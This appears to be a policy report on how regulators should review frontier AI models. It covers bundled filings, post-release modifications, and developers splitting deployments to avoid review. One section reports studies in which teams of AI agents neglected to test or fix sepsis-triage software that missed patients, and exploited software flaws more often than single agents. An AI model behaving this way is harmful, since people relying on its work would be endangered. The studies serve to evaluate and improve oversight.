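The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer put several medical devices into one application. Its nonbinding guidance, *Bundling Multiple Devices or Multiple Indications in a Single Submission* (2007), lists three considerations: whether the supporting data are similar, whether mainly one group of reviewers will handle the application, and whether the devices or their uses are similar. Several sizes of one heart valve can share an application. Different types of device sometimes can too, if doctors use them in the same procedure or one is an accessory to the other.

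Each device in the bundle must still meet the legal requirements that apply to it. This rule would prevent the mistake in the chat app and programming interface example, because the strong app could not make up for the weak interface.

The FDA's review of a bundle takes as long as the device that needs the longest review. If a manufacturer bundles a high-risk device, which needs full approval, with one that needs only the lighter clearance procedure, the longer timetable and higher-tier fee apply to both. The manufacturer may withdraw a device that is delaying the others and file it again later for another fee. If the FDA thinks a device does not belong in the bundle, it puts the application on hold and asks the manufacturer to remove the device. The manufacturer can comply, withdraw the whole application or appeal.

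The FDA's example of blood-typing chemicals is close to what an AI authority would need. If the chemicals for the ABO blood groups are ready for approval but the one for the Rh factor still has problems, the agency may approve the ABO ones alone once the manufacturer removes mention of the Rh chemical from the label. An AI authority could likewise clear agent mode while it studied network access, if the developer switched that feature off and stopped advertising it.

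But the guidance deals mainly with manufacturers that combine too much, partly because they pay one fee per application. Bundling is optional, so manufacturers can file separate applications instead. For AI, the greater danger is that developers combine too little, so an authority would need the power to join a developer's separate filings.

The guidance also covers changes that affect several products. A manufacturer that alters the device used to program several types of pacemaker can file once for all of them. An AI developer that replaces a filter protecting five models could do the same, as long as the tests covered each model.

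### Models, systems and families in EU law

The EU AI Act separates models from systems. According to the European Commission, a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. An AI agent is usually a system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply to it. However, most systems do not need an outside assessment before launch, and the safety chapter of the EU Code covers only developers of models with systemic risk.

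The Code compensates for this by including the surrounding system in the model's assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories should consider the software around a model and the computing power it will have in use, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. They must test the model with tools and supporting software that at least match those of the products they plan. The developer in the hacking example plans both features, so it would have to test them together.

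Duties are weaker when another company adds a feature. If a developer sells a model without network access and a customer builds it into an agent with network access, the developer's duty depends on whether it could have foreseen this. The customer would need an assessment only if its product fell into a high-risk category.

In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably count as two versions of one model, and a single Model Report could cover both but would have to describe how their risks and safeguards differ.

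Under the Code, a developer may also write one report for several models, but only if officials could not understand its risk assessment or safeguards for one model without reference to the others. This would suit a model and the separate AI filter that protects it. Models do not qualify merely because they belong to the same family or are released on the same day.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

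Developers often release models that are no more dangerous than ones they have already assessed, and the Code reduces the work for these. The developer picks a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment, with the report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

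The new model must then meet three conditions for a given risk. First, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and small increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must not know of any other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially raise the risk.

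If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange independent outside testing for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. It can also skip the public summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the updates due every six months too. It must still file a Model Report and justify the comparison there. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

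Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a sensible way to save effort on model families. The comparison is between single versions, so a developer cannot use a well-protected version of the old model to excuse a poorly protected version of the new one. Treating each risk separately also helps, because a new model might match its predecessor on biology but be much better at hacking, and would then need outside testing only for hacking.

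It is unclear whether a model that received these exemptions can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases could accumulate over several releases. The quick tests may also miss a change that matters only when many copies of a model work together.

### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly offer agents that work in teams. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 give good reasons to doubt that a single agent's behavior reliably predicts the team's, so officials may need to test more than one copy.

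*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

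In the other software task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
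| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 | 12 to 17 |

A drop of 59 points means the team's software missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Officials could not have predicted the team's result from the single agent's score or from the gap on another task.

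Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to about 4. This explanation fits the news task less well.

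Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the software. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the team's score by about 32 points on average. The weights and the task had not changed, so a clearance for "use in teams" would mean little unless it specified how the developer organizes the team.

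The study is limited to Claude models and to tasks that force a choice between safety and cost. A team that chose to save money was not disobeying anyone. But the result also matters for hazard tests, because Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They made this comparison in each of 77 scenarios they built, where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code.

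Teams of agents usually did worse than a single agent. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent. In the clinic, when facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent succeeded in 92.6 percent of cases and separate agents in 56.9 percent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap narrowed, with the single agent succeeding in 96.8 percent of cases and separate agents in 92.8 percent.

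Some failures were simple to fix. Three added instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. In the group orders and bookings, agents often committed before reading their messages, and a software check that made them read first helped considerably. A poor team result may therefore be a reason to clear a model with a condition on how the shared platform works, rather than to refuse it.

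Testing one agent more thoroughly may not help, as a simple example shows. Ten agents each send one request to one of two servers, and each server can handle five requests. Every agent picks each server half the time. If the agents choose independently, the servers together handle 8.8 requests on average. If all ten follow the same coin toss, they all go to one server, which handles five. An official who tested a single agent would see the same 50-50 behavior in both cases.

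*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found this effect in groups of nine agents. With two models, the researchers gave the agents in a group either the same random number or different ones. The agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups completed markedly different amounts of work. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) recommends testing whole populations of agents for this reason. At the widest gap in its road-choice experiment, agents averaged 80.2 minutes and people averaged 43.5.

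Assessing agents separately can therefore miss group behavior, at least on the ordinary tasks in these studies. Joint filing solves only part of the problem. A developer that sells a ready-made team of agents can file it as one product, but nobody plans or files the group that forms when 50 customers' agents try to book the same clinic.

Officials could deal with such groups by adding a shared test to the model's own review, in which many copies act for different users. This would take many hours of testing. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that a single run of the 74 scenarios they plan to release, with every arrangement of agents, takes about 370 hours if testers run them one after another. That is about half of a 30-day review, though testers could run many at the same time.

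### Changes to a model after release

In the EU, the effect of a later change depends on who makes it. If the original developer trains a model further, whether before or after release, it still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The developer therefore does not file a new notification.

Another company that modifies the model legally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The earlier example model was trained with 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the limit is 2.4 × 10^25. A company could use 2 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider, even though a model trained from scratch with that much compute would be at twice the EU threshold for systemic risk.

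Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24, or one-seventh of the limit in the example. Developers increasingly keep their training figures secret, so two companies making the same change could have different duties only because one knows more about the original.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A company can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and can add network access without any training. The European Commission's underlying test is broader and covers significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission says that its guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission describes the one-third figure as the point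 at which modifiers take on duties, so most companies will treat that figure as the rule.

For most models, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification to the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Code has a better test for changes by the original developer. A signatory must update its Model Report if a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, and new ways of building the model into products. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The developer in the hacking example would have to reassess the whole product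 before adding network access in June, but would not then need anyone's permission.

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the term. Developers therefore have to judge whether a new tool or a longer-running agent mode counts as a substantial modification.

The original FRONTIER Act would have required the same kind of report. It would have given a Commerce Department official 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Until then, developers would have had to rely on the bill's compute definition, which follows fine-tuning with "or other substantial modification" and so suggests that all fine-tuning is substantial. On that reading, a developer would have to submit a new report after fine-tuning its model to adjust its tone, but might not have to after giving the model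 access to a bank's systems.

| Rule | Change that triggers a duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, original developer | Materially undermines the case for safety | Reassess and update the report before release |
| EU guidelines, other companies | Uses over a third of the original compute | Take on a provider's duties |
| California SB 53 | Substantial modification, undefined | Publish a report by release |
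| FRONTIER Act, original | Substantial modification, criteria to follow | Publish a report by release |
| American AI Security Act | Substantial modification | Give the NSA access and wait |

A useful definition of "substantial modification" would list the changes that count: a higher score on a hazard test, new tools, longer unsupervised work, weaker safeguards, a much wider group of users, and publication of the weights. It would exclude changes that only make a model safer, such as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5. If replacing a filter triggered a 30-day standstill, customers would have to keep using the flawed filter for a month or lose the product.

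### Changes approved in advance

Since 2022, US law has addressed this problem for medical devices by allowing a manufacturer to include a plan for later changes in its application to the FDA. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. For AI software, the plan describes each change, how it will be tested, what results it must achieve, and its likely benefits and risks. A company whose software reads heart scans might get advance permission to retrain it on new scans, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. The company would need to file a new application to use the software to diagnose lung disease.

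A plan for a frontier model could work much the same way. It might let the developer replace a filter if the new one blocks at least as many dangerous requests, and retrain the model if its hazard score rises by no more than two points. The developer would need a fresh review to give the model new tools, let it work unsupervised for longer or publish its weights. The developer would log every change, and officials could check a sample.

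A medical device's intended use limits how far the changes can go, but a general-purpose model has no such limit, so the plan would depend heavily on the quality of the hazard tests. Officials would also need to compare each update with the version they originally cleared. If they compared it only with the previous update, ten increases of two percentage points could raise a model's hazard test score from 12 percent to 32 percent without a new filing.

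## Splitting a deployment to avoid review

Splitting means dividing one deployment into parts so that each falls below the threshold for review. A law can counter this with an aggregation rule, which adds related parts together before testing them against the threshold. Most AI laws have few such rules, partly because they do not yet make developers wait before deploying. A law that imposed a waiting period, or standstill, would give developers a strong reason to split.

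### What avoiding a review is worth

If a 30-day review cost a developer a hypothetical $20 million a day in lost sales, avoiding it would be worth $600 million. If officials detected one evasion in four, the developer would pay a quarter of any fine on average, so only a fine above $2.4 billion would deter evasion.

If officials can also take the model off sale until it has been reviewed, a developer that is caught still loses the $600 million, so the fine needed for deterrence falls by the same amount.

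| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the model stays on sale | Fine needed if it is withdrawn for a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 25% | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| 75% | $800 million | $200 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 25 to 75 percent cuts the fine needed to deter splitting by two-thirds if the model stays on sale, and by almost nine-tenths if officials withdraw it.

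The example probably overstates the gain, because some customers who cannot buy a model in June will buy it in July. It also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and the fear of prosecution. But the fines in AI law are so far below these figures that correcting the example would hardly matter for most developers.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3 percent fine would reach $2.4 billion only if the company's turnover were at least $80 billion. Before fining a company, the Commission must also establish that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

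New York's fines are small by comparison. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with sales of $20 million a day would recover $1 million in 72 minutes.

Under the version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July, a developer that failed to publish a required report could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would have to last 2,400 days to cost $2.4 billion. The $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order would reach that sum in 240 days, but it is only half of what the developer in the example earns each day. Prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations are probably the stronger deterrent. The revised bill may change these amounts.

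None of these three laws and bills requires a routine 30-day wait, so their fines apply to other breaches. But if legislators added such a wait and kept the same fines, a developer could treat the fine as a modest fee for deploying early.

### Five ways to divide a deployment

A developer can divide a deployment by time, model, company, form of release or country. Each division can have an ordinary business reason.

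| Division | What falls below the trigger | Ordinary reason for doing the same |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Each of many small updates | Small changes are easier to test and undo |
| Model | Each of several models that work together | Specialized models are cheaper to run |
| Company | Each affiliate or partner | Joint ventures, investors, outside contractors |
| Form of release | A preview, a test program or internal use | Finding flaws while there are few users |
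| Country | A launch outside the authority's territory | Language, demand, local law |

Splitting a deployment over time is the hardest form to police, because developers update hosted models constantly and each update can look minor. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new report after "a significant change" in how it deploys a model, such as a new feature that calls for a new risk assessment. It is not clear that a series of small changes would together count as significant.

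A product can also send each request to one of several specialized models, none trained with enough compute to be covered. A related gap can arise when a company keeps a large model internal and releases only a distilled version. In the EU, distillation does not entirely exempt a model from the rules. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether the smaller version is general-purpose.

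Lawmakers have handled splits between companies better than other kinds of splitting, at least in tests of size. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York and California both add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. The FRONTIER Act does the same for revenue and spending, but its definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. The definition covers control "through an intermediary." Read literally, that includes a subsidiary owned through another company but not one the parent owns directly, so a court would probably read the definition more broadly.

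The form of release matters because each law defines the start of deployment differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model is not deployment. That exception is sensible for a dozen professional testers but less so for a "test program" with 500 paying companies, and the bill doesn't limit the number of outsiders. Its rule for confidential deployments is stricter. A developer may delay the public report on security grounds, but only if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time the deployment starts.

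Launching abroad first would do little to help an American developer avoid review under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's definition of deployment includes foreign commerce. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a model trained there is covered wherever its customers live. A company can still stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold an upcoming multimodal model from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. An authority has little reason to complain about a product its public does not receive.

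### Staged release

A staged release can look the same to outsiders as a deployment split to avoid review. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few partners before anyone else, and OpenAI restricted the riskiest abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of trusted testers. Both limited the damage an undiscovered flaw could do. A rule that treated every partial release as suspicious would push developers toward large, sudden launches, which are less safe and harder to reverse.

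Whether a developer disclosed its whole plan is a better sign of why it split a deployment than the motive it gives, since most developers will have several motives and will mention the respectable ones. A company that is releasing in stages for safety has no reason to hide the last stage and can say in advance what would make it stop. An authority could accept one filing for the full sequence, test the model with everything the sequence will include so that splitting the deployment doesn't reduce the review, and require another filing only if the plan changes or an early stage goes badly.

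### Evidence that developers have done this

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has split a deployment to avoid review. De Mooy warns that compute "can be structured under a threshold" and that later training that uses little compute can change a model's abilities without crossing one, but she names no developer that has done either.

This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because until recently developers had little to avoid, and the incentive in the example above does not yet exist in law. American review is voluntary, the EU does not make developers wait for an answer, and the Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026.

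Splitting would also be hard to detect. Economists look for tax avoidance by checking whether reported incomes cluster just below a tax threshold. In principle, researchers could check whether training runs cluster just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But developers increasingly withhold their compute figures, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish a run at 95 percent of the threshold from one at 150 percent.

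The nearest documented case in the AI industry concerns merger review. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes how Nvidia obtained a nonexclusive license to the technology of the chip designer Groq and agreed to hire its key employees, instead of buying the company's stock or assets. Apparently because of this structure, the companies did not file for American merger review. The case shows how a filing duty tied to one legal form can miss a deal in another form that may have much the same effect. It does not prove that the companies broke the law, since companies license technology and hire engineers for many reasons.

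### Time limits and linked deals in EU merger law

If a company buys parts of a business from the same seller in several deals within two years, Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats them as one merger, which takes place on the date of the last deal. The European Commission reviews the earlier deals along with the last one, even if they were too small to notify when they happened. It does not have to prove that anyone meant to avoid review.

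Because the rule is easy to apply, a buyer can easily plan around it by waiting 25 months or dealing with another seller. Two years would also be an odd period for AI, because a model may be obsolete by then. A shorter period would make waiting easier, and a longer one would link versions that have almost nothing in common.

### The American rule on avoidance

American merger law uses a general standard instead of a fixed period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), officials disregard any transaction or device intended to avoid the filing duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

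Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business in 2016 is the best-known case of a split deal. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended. A specially created company bought 95 percent of the business's shares for about €800, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5 percent and for options on the rest. Canon took control after competition authorities had cleared the deal. The FTC treated the special company as a device for avoiding review, and Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million for carrying out part of the merger too early.

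The European Commission cleared the merger without conditions, but Toshiba had wanted to avoid the delay. An AI developer could have the same motive with a model it correctly believes is safe, so an authority should not assume that only developers of dangerous models will try to avoid review. The FTC's position that a device which merely delays a filing is also unlawful would suit AI well, since a harmful model may do most of its damage in the first weeks of deployment.

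The American rule's weak point is that it depends on the companies' purpose. Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* shows that the agency considers whether the companies had reasons other than avoidance. Canon's arrangement had almost no other purpose. But a software company that releases small updates can point to decades of ordinary practice, and officials would seldom win without an incriminating email.

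Exemptions also need monitoring. In 2003, FTC staff advised that a special dividend could never count as a way to avoid review. Such a dividend moves cash out of a company before its sale, which can reduce the value of the deal. The FTC later withdrew the advice and now examines the transaction as a whole. An AI authority that promised never to question some class of update, such as new versions of an existing tool, might also have to withdraw its promise.

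### Subsidies and cash deposits

EU governments must notify most subsidies to the European Commission and wait for its approval, so state aid law is a form of pre-clearance. The General Block Exemption Regulation exempts aid below set amounts from this requirement, and Article 4 forbids governments from artificially splitting an aid scheme or project to get below those amounts. Because "artificially" is open to dispute, the regulation adds a mechanical test for regional investment aid, under which similar investments that one corporate group starts in the same small region within three years count as a single project.

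The remedy is also worth copying. If a government pays aid without the required approval, the company usually has to repay it with interest, even if nobody intended to cheat. An AI authority cannot recover a month of early sales as easily, but it could withdraw a hosted model until the missed review was over. In the example, that power is worth as much as $600 million in fines.

In the United States, splitting cash deposits to prevent a bank from reporting them is a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add up a customer's deposits over a day. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid part of a casino debt with bank checks of less than $10,000 each, because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Within the year, Congress removed the requirement to prove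 such knowledge.

Enforcement then reached people who had nothing to hide. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $33,000 from the owner of a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, who had kept her deposits small because she believed it saved the bank paperwork. The government later returned the money, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A pattern of activity just under a threshold therefore justifies asking questions, but it is weak evidence of bad intent.

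Structuring law can also rely on banks, which see every deposit and must report suspicious ones, so the government does not depend on the customer's honesty. AI law has no equivalent, because no outsider sees every change to a model. An authority could partly make up for this by running the same hazard test every month on the public version. This would detect a gradual rise in dangerous capabilities even if the developer filed nothing, although filters might hide some of what the underlying model can do.

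### Dividing projects in environmental review

Federal agencies in the United States must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A highway department might prefer to study one long road with serious effects as ten short roads with minor effects. Courts have often asked whether each part has "independent utility," meaning that it would be worth building alone. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the energy regulator was wrong to review four upgrades to one gas pipeline separately, because the upgrades were connected and close together in time.

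Independent utility would be a poor test for AI. Agent mode and network access would each pass because each is worth selling alone, yet in the earlier example they were dangerous only together. A hundred small updates may also each be useful enough to pass, even if they add up to a large change.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made environmental reviews easier to defend. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents argued that the agency should have studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway's supporters. The Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges must give agencies considerable room to decide how far a review extends.

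The case concerned other companies' oil wells and refineries, so it did not give developers permission to split up their own projects. It matters for AI law mainly because it affects who decides whether linked releases are reviewed together. If a statute doesn't address the question, courts may defer to the agency whichever way it chooses. Regulations can also be withdrawn, as happened in 2025 when the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew rules that had required agencies to study closely connected actions together. If legislators consider a rule on linked releases essential, it is safer to put it in the statute.

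### Five updates of four points

Suppose an authority has cleared a model that completes 12 percent of the tasks in a hazard test, and a rise of 10 percentage points triggers a new review. The developer then releases five updates that each raise the score by 4 points.

| Update | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since last reviewed version | Reviewed under an aggregation rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
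| 1 | 16% | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 8 | No |
| 3 | 24% | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 28% | 4 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 32% | 4 | 8 | No |

If officials compare each update only with the one before, they review none of them, even though the score rises by 20 points in total. If they compare each update with the last version they reviewed, the third triggers a review. Assuming they clear it, 24 percent becomes the new starting point, and a sixth update of the same size would trigger the next review.

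A time limit like the one in EU merger law would do worse. If the law added up only the updates from the past 12 months and the developer released one every seven months, no 12-month period would contain more than two. The total would never exceed 8 points, so officials would never review any of the updates.

Comparing each update with the last reviewed version also makes the measurement more reliable. If the test has 100 independent tasks and testers draw a fresh set each time, the standard error of the difference between scores of 12 and 16 percent is about 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point difference. Between 12 and 24 percent, the standard error is about 5.4 points, so the 12-point rise is more than twice the standard error. An authority that judged each update separately would mostly be measuring noise, even if every developer were honest.

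When the third update triggers the review, the public already has the first two. Officials should therefore be able to reconsider the whole 12-point rise. If they could refuse only the last 4 points, the model would stay at 20 percent even if the review showed 20 percent was too high. The EU avoids this problem with mergers by treating linked deals as a single merger, which brings the earlier deals into the review.

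The authority should also keep a separate baseline for each danger, because rises of 4 points each in hacking, biology and deception don't add up to a meaningful 12-point rise.

### Aggregation in AI laws and bills

The AI laws in force add up mainly compute and revenue, but none has an express rule for adding up small increases in a model's capabilities.

| Text | What it adds together | What it leaves out |
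|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | All training compute of one model over its life | Later gains without much training |
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, changes since the last Model Report | No express rule for small changes |
| California and New York | Revenue of affiliates | Small modifications |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Compute, plus affiliates' revenue and spending | Small modifications, except through outside assessors |
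| SAFE AI Act, draft | Growth in capability over time, if CAISI sets a limit | Details left to CAISI |

The EU's compute test is hard to avoid by splitting training over time, because the European Commission counts cumulative training compute and treats the original provider's later training as part of the same model. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by giving an update a new name. According to Orrick, an earlier version of the Commission's guidelines had allowed that a modification might create a new model. Once a model is over the threshold, however, further compute triggers nothing new.

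The EU Code of Practice comes closest to the rule in the worked case. A developer must update its Model Report if the reasons in the last report no longer hold, so that report is the baseline for later changes. But the developer judges this itself, and it could conclude each time that the latest small change made no material difference.

In March 2026, New York dropped a rule that partly relied on a developer's total spending across models. According to Cooley, the original law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Dividing the work among several models would not have reduced the total. The amended law uses revenue instead, and officials cannot tell from revenue how a company has divided its training.

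The best safeguard in the original FRONTIER Act comes from the independent organizations that would assess the largest developers at least every six months. An organization would have to report within seven days if new information, new abilities or material changes to a model meant that its earlier favorable finding no longer held. Because the comparison is with the last assessment, this rule would catch gradual change. Smaller frontier developers would not need such an assessor.

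The bill also has strong rules against evading an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. The order would cover modified versions of the model and bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helped the developer get around it. The drafters used this wording only for emergencies, though similar wording in the rules on ordinary reports would have closed many of the gaps described above.

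Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If the limit were 10 points in six months, five 4-point updates in that period would break it just as one 20-point update would, so a company couldn't evade the limit by splitting an update. But someone would have to measure capability growth well enough to enforce the limit.

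### What aggregation costs honest developers

An aggregation rule need not produce many more reviews. In the worked case, the five small updates together trigger one review, as would a single release that raised the score by 20 points. The rule mainly removes the advantage of releasing in small steps, but developers can still do so for other reasons.

Waiting for clearance should also cost a developer much less for an update than for a new product. Customers can keep using the version officials have already cleared, so the developer loses only the extra sales the improvement would have brought. This weakens the incentive to split a deployment and makes a standstill on updates easier to justify than the $600 million example might suggest.

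However, the burden falls arbitrarily. The third update in the example may be a minor improvement from a small team, but it has to wait because two other teams released theirs first. If the update also fixed a security flaw, the wait could leave customers exposed, so the law would need to let a developer release the fix separately, provided it did not raise the hazard score.

Testing every version would be expensive for a company that changes its model each week. An authority could ask for a full hazard test once a month, plus one before any type of change on a published list. The developer might then discover that its model had crossed the threshold for review a few weeks earlier. A grace period for developers that report this promptly seems fair, since otherwise they would have a reason to test less often.

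Random error would cause some needless reviews. Suppose a model's true score stays at 12 percent and testers run a new set of 100 tasks each month. Over a year, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one result will be 10 points above the original by luck. With 400 tasks a month, the chance is negligible. A developer that gets a surprising result should be allowed to repeat the test with more tasks before the standstill begins.

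Aggregation is hardest on companies that build on someone else's model. A small firm cannot know what the original developer or other customers have done, so adding all their changes together would make it responsible for the actions of companies it has no connection to. The rule should combine companies' changes only when one company controls another or when they are carrying out a common plan.

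An objective test should probably decide whether a review is due, and intent should affect only the penalty. Developers whose updates unintentionally added up to more than 10 points would go through the review without a fine, while those that had planned the steps to avoid review would also face a substantial fine.

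## Costs, agency capacity and the dispute over prior approval

Rules against splitting are worth having only if the review they protect is worth its cost. People in the technology industry are on both sides of the dispute over that cost. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block unsafe models, and OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on superintelligence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the largest companies were asking for rules that they could afford and start-ups could not.

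### The case for prior approval

When OpenAI proposed to rely on disclosure and liability, Khan objected that some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can recall published weights or reverse an epidemic in court. Critics of prior approval can fairly reply that most releases carry no such danger. In June, Anthropic switched off two hosted models within hours of an order. A government that can act that fast has less need to approve hosted models in advance. An American approval rule also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing weights, so it would do the most good when an American developer has a dangerous capability that no open model has matched.

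The developer also knows far more about its model than anyone else. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) argues that approval narrows this gap, because a company must produce experiments that satisfy the regulator before it can sell a model. A government that can only punish violations afterwards has to find the problem itself. But officials may be unable to judge the experiments. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of global AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An agency without experts would tend to approve whatever a company presented well. It would be just as bad at reading audits or proving a violation in court, though, so its lack of expertise is mainly a reason to hire experts.

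Salvador adds that developers collect most of the rewards from a powerful model while the public bears much of the risk, so they take bigger risks than the public would accept. Sacks replies that lawsuits already expose developers to huge costs if their products enable a serious attack. However, that exposure is limited to what a company can pay.

Approval before training could also protect a model from theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Under Salvador's scheme, the developer would have to show before the run begins how it will guard the weights. A security standard might achieve much of this without prior approval, provided that someone inspected the developer.

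### The case against

On a podcast in August 2026, Sacks called prior approval a "DMV for AI," after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that models would wait in line for testing, said that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products, and concluded that China would win.

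Much of the delay he describes is the companies' own testing. According to Salvador, the FDA takes 6 to 10 months to decide after a drug company finishes its trials and applies. Even that would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks after the broad launch of GPT-5.6, so a six-month review of GPT-5.6 would have outlasted the model's time at the frontier. Most of the American proposals that set a deadline set it at 30 to 90 days. Whether an agency could meet that deadline depends on its staff.

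A delay does more damage when the model is useful for defense. Anderljung and colleagues point out that AI which finds software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, but only if defenders find and fix the flaws first. Supporters of approval can answer that selected defenders should get the model during the review, as some did with Mythos. This helps a large bank or cloud company more than a small hospital left off the list.

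Sacks's argument about China is weaker than it sounds. Reviewing a finished model delays sales, but the developer can keep working on the next model in the meantime, though it loses revenue that would have paid for that work. Chinese companies also wait for acceptance at home, although China's tests are mostly about content. The argument is stronger against Amodei's suggested wait before a model helps build its successor, because that wait would slow research directly.

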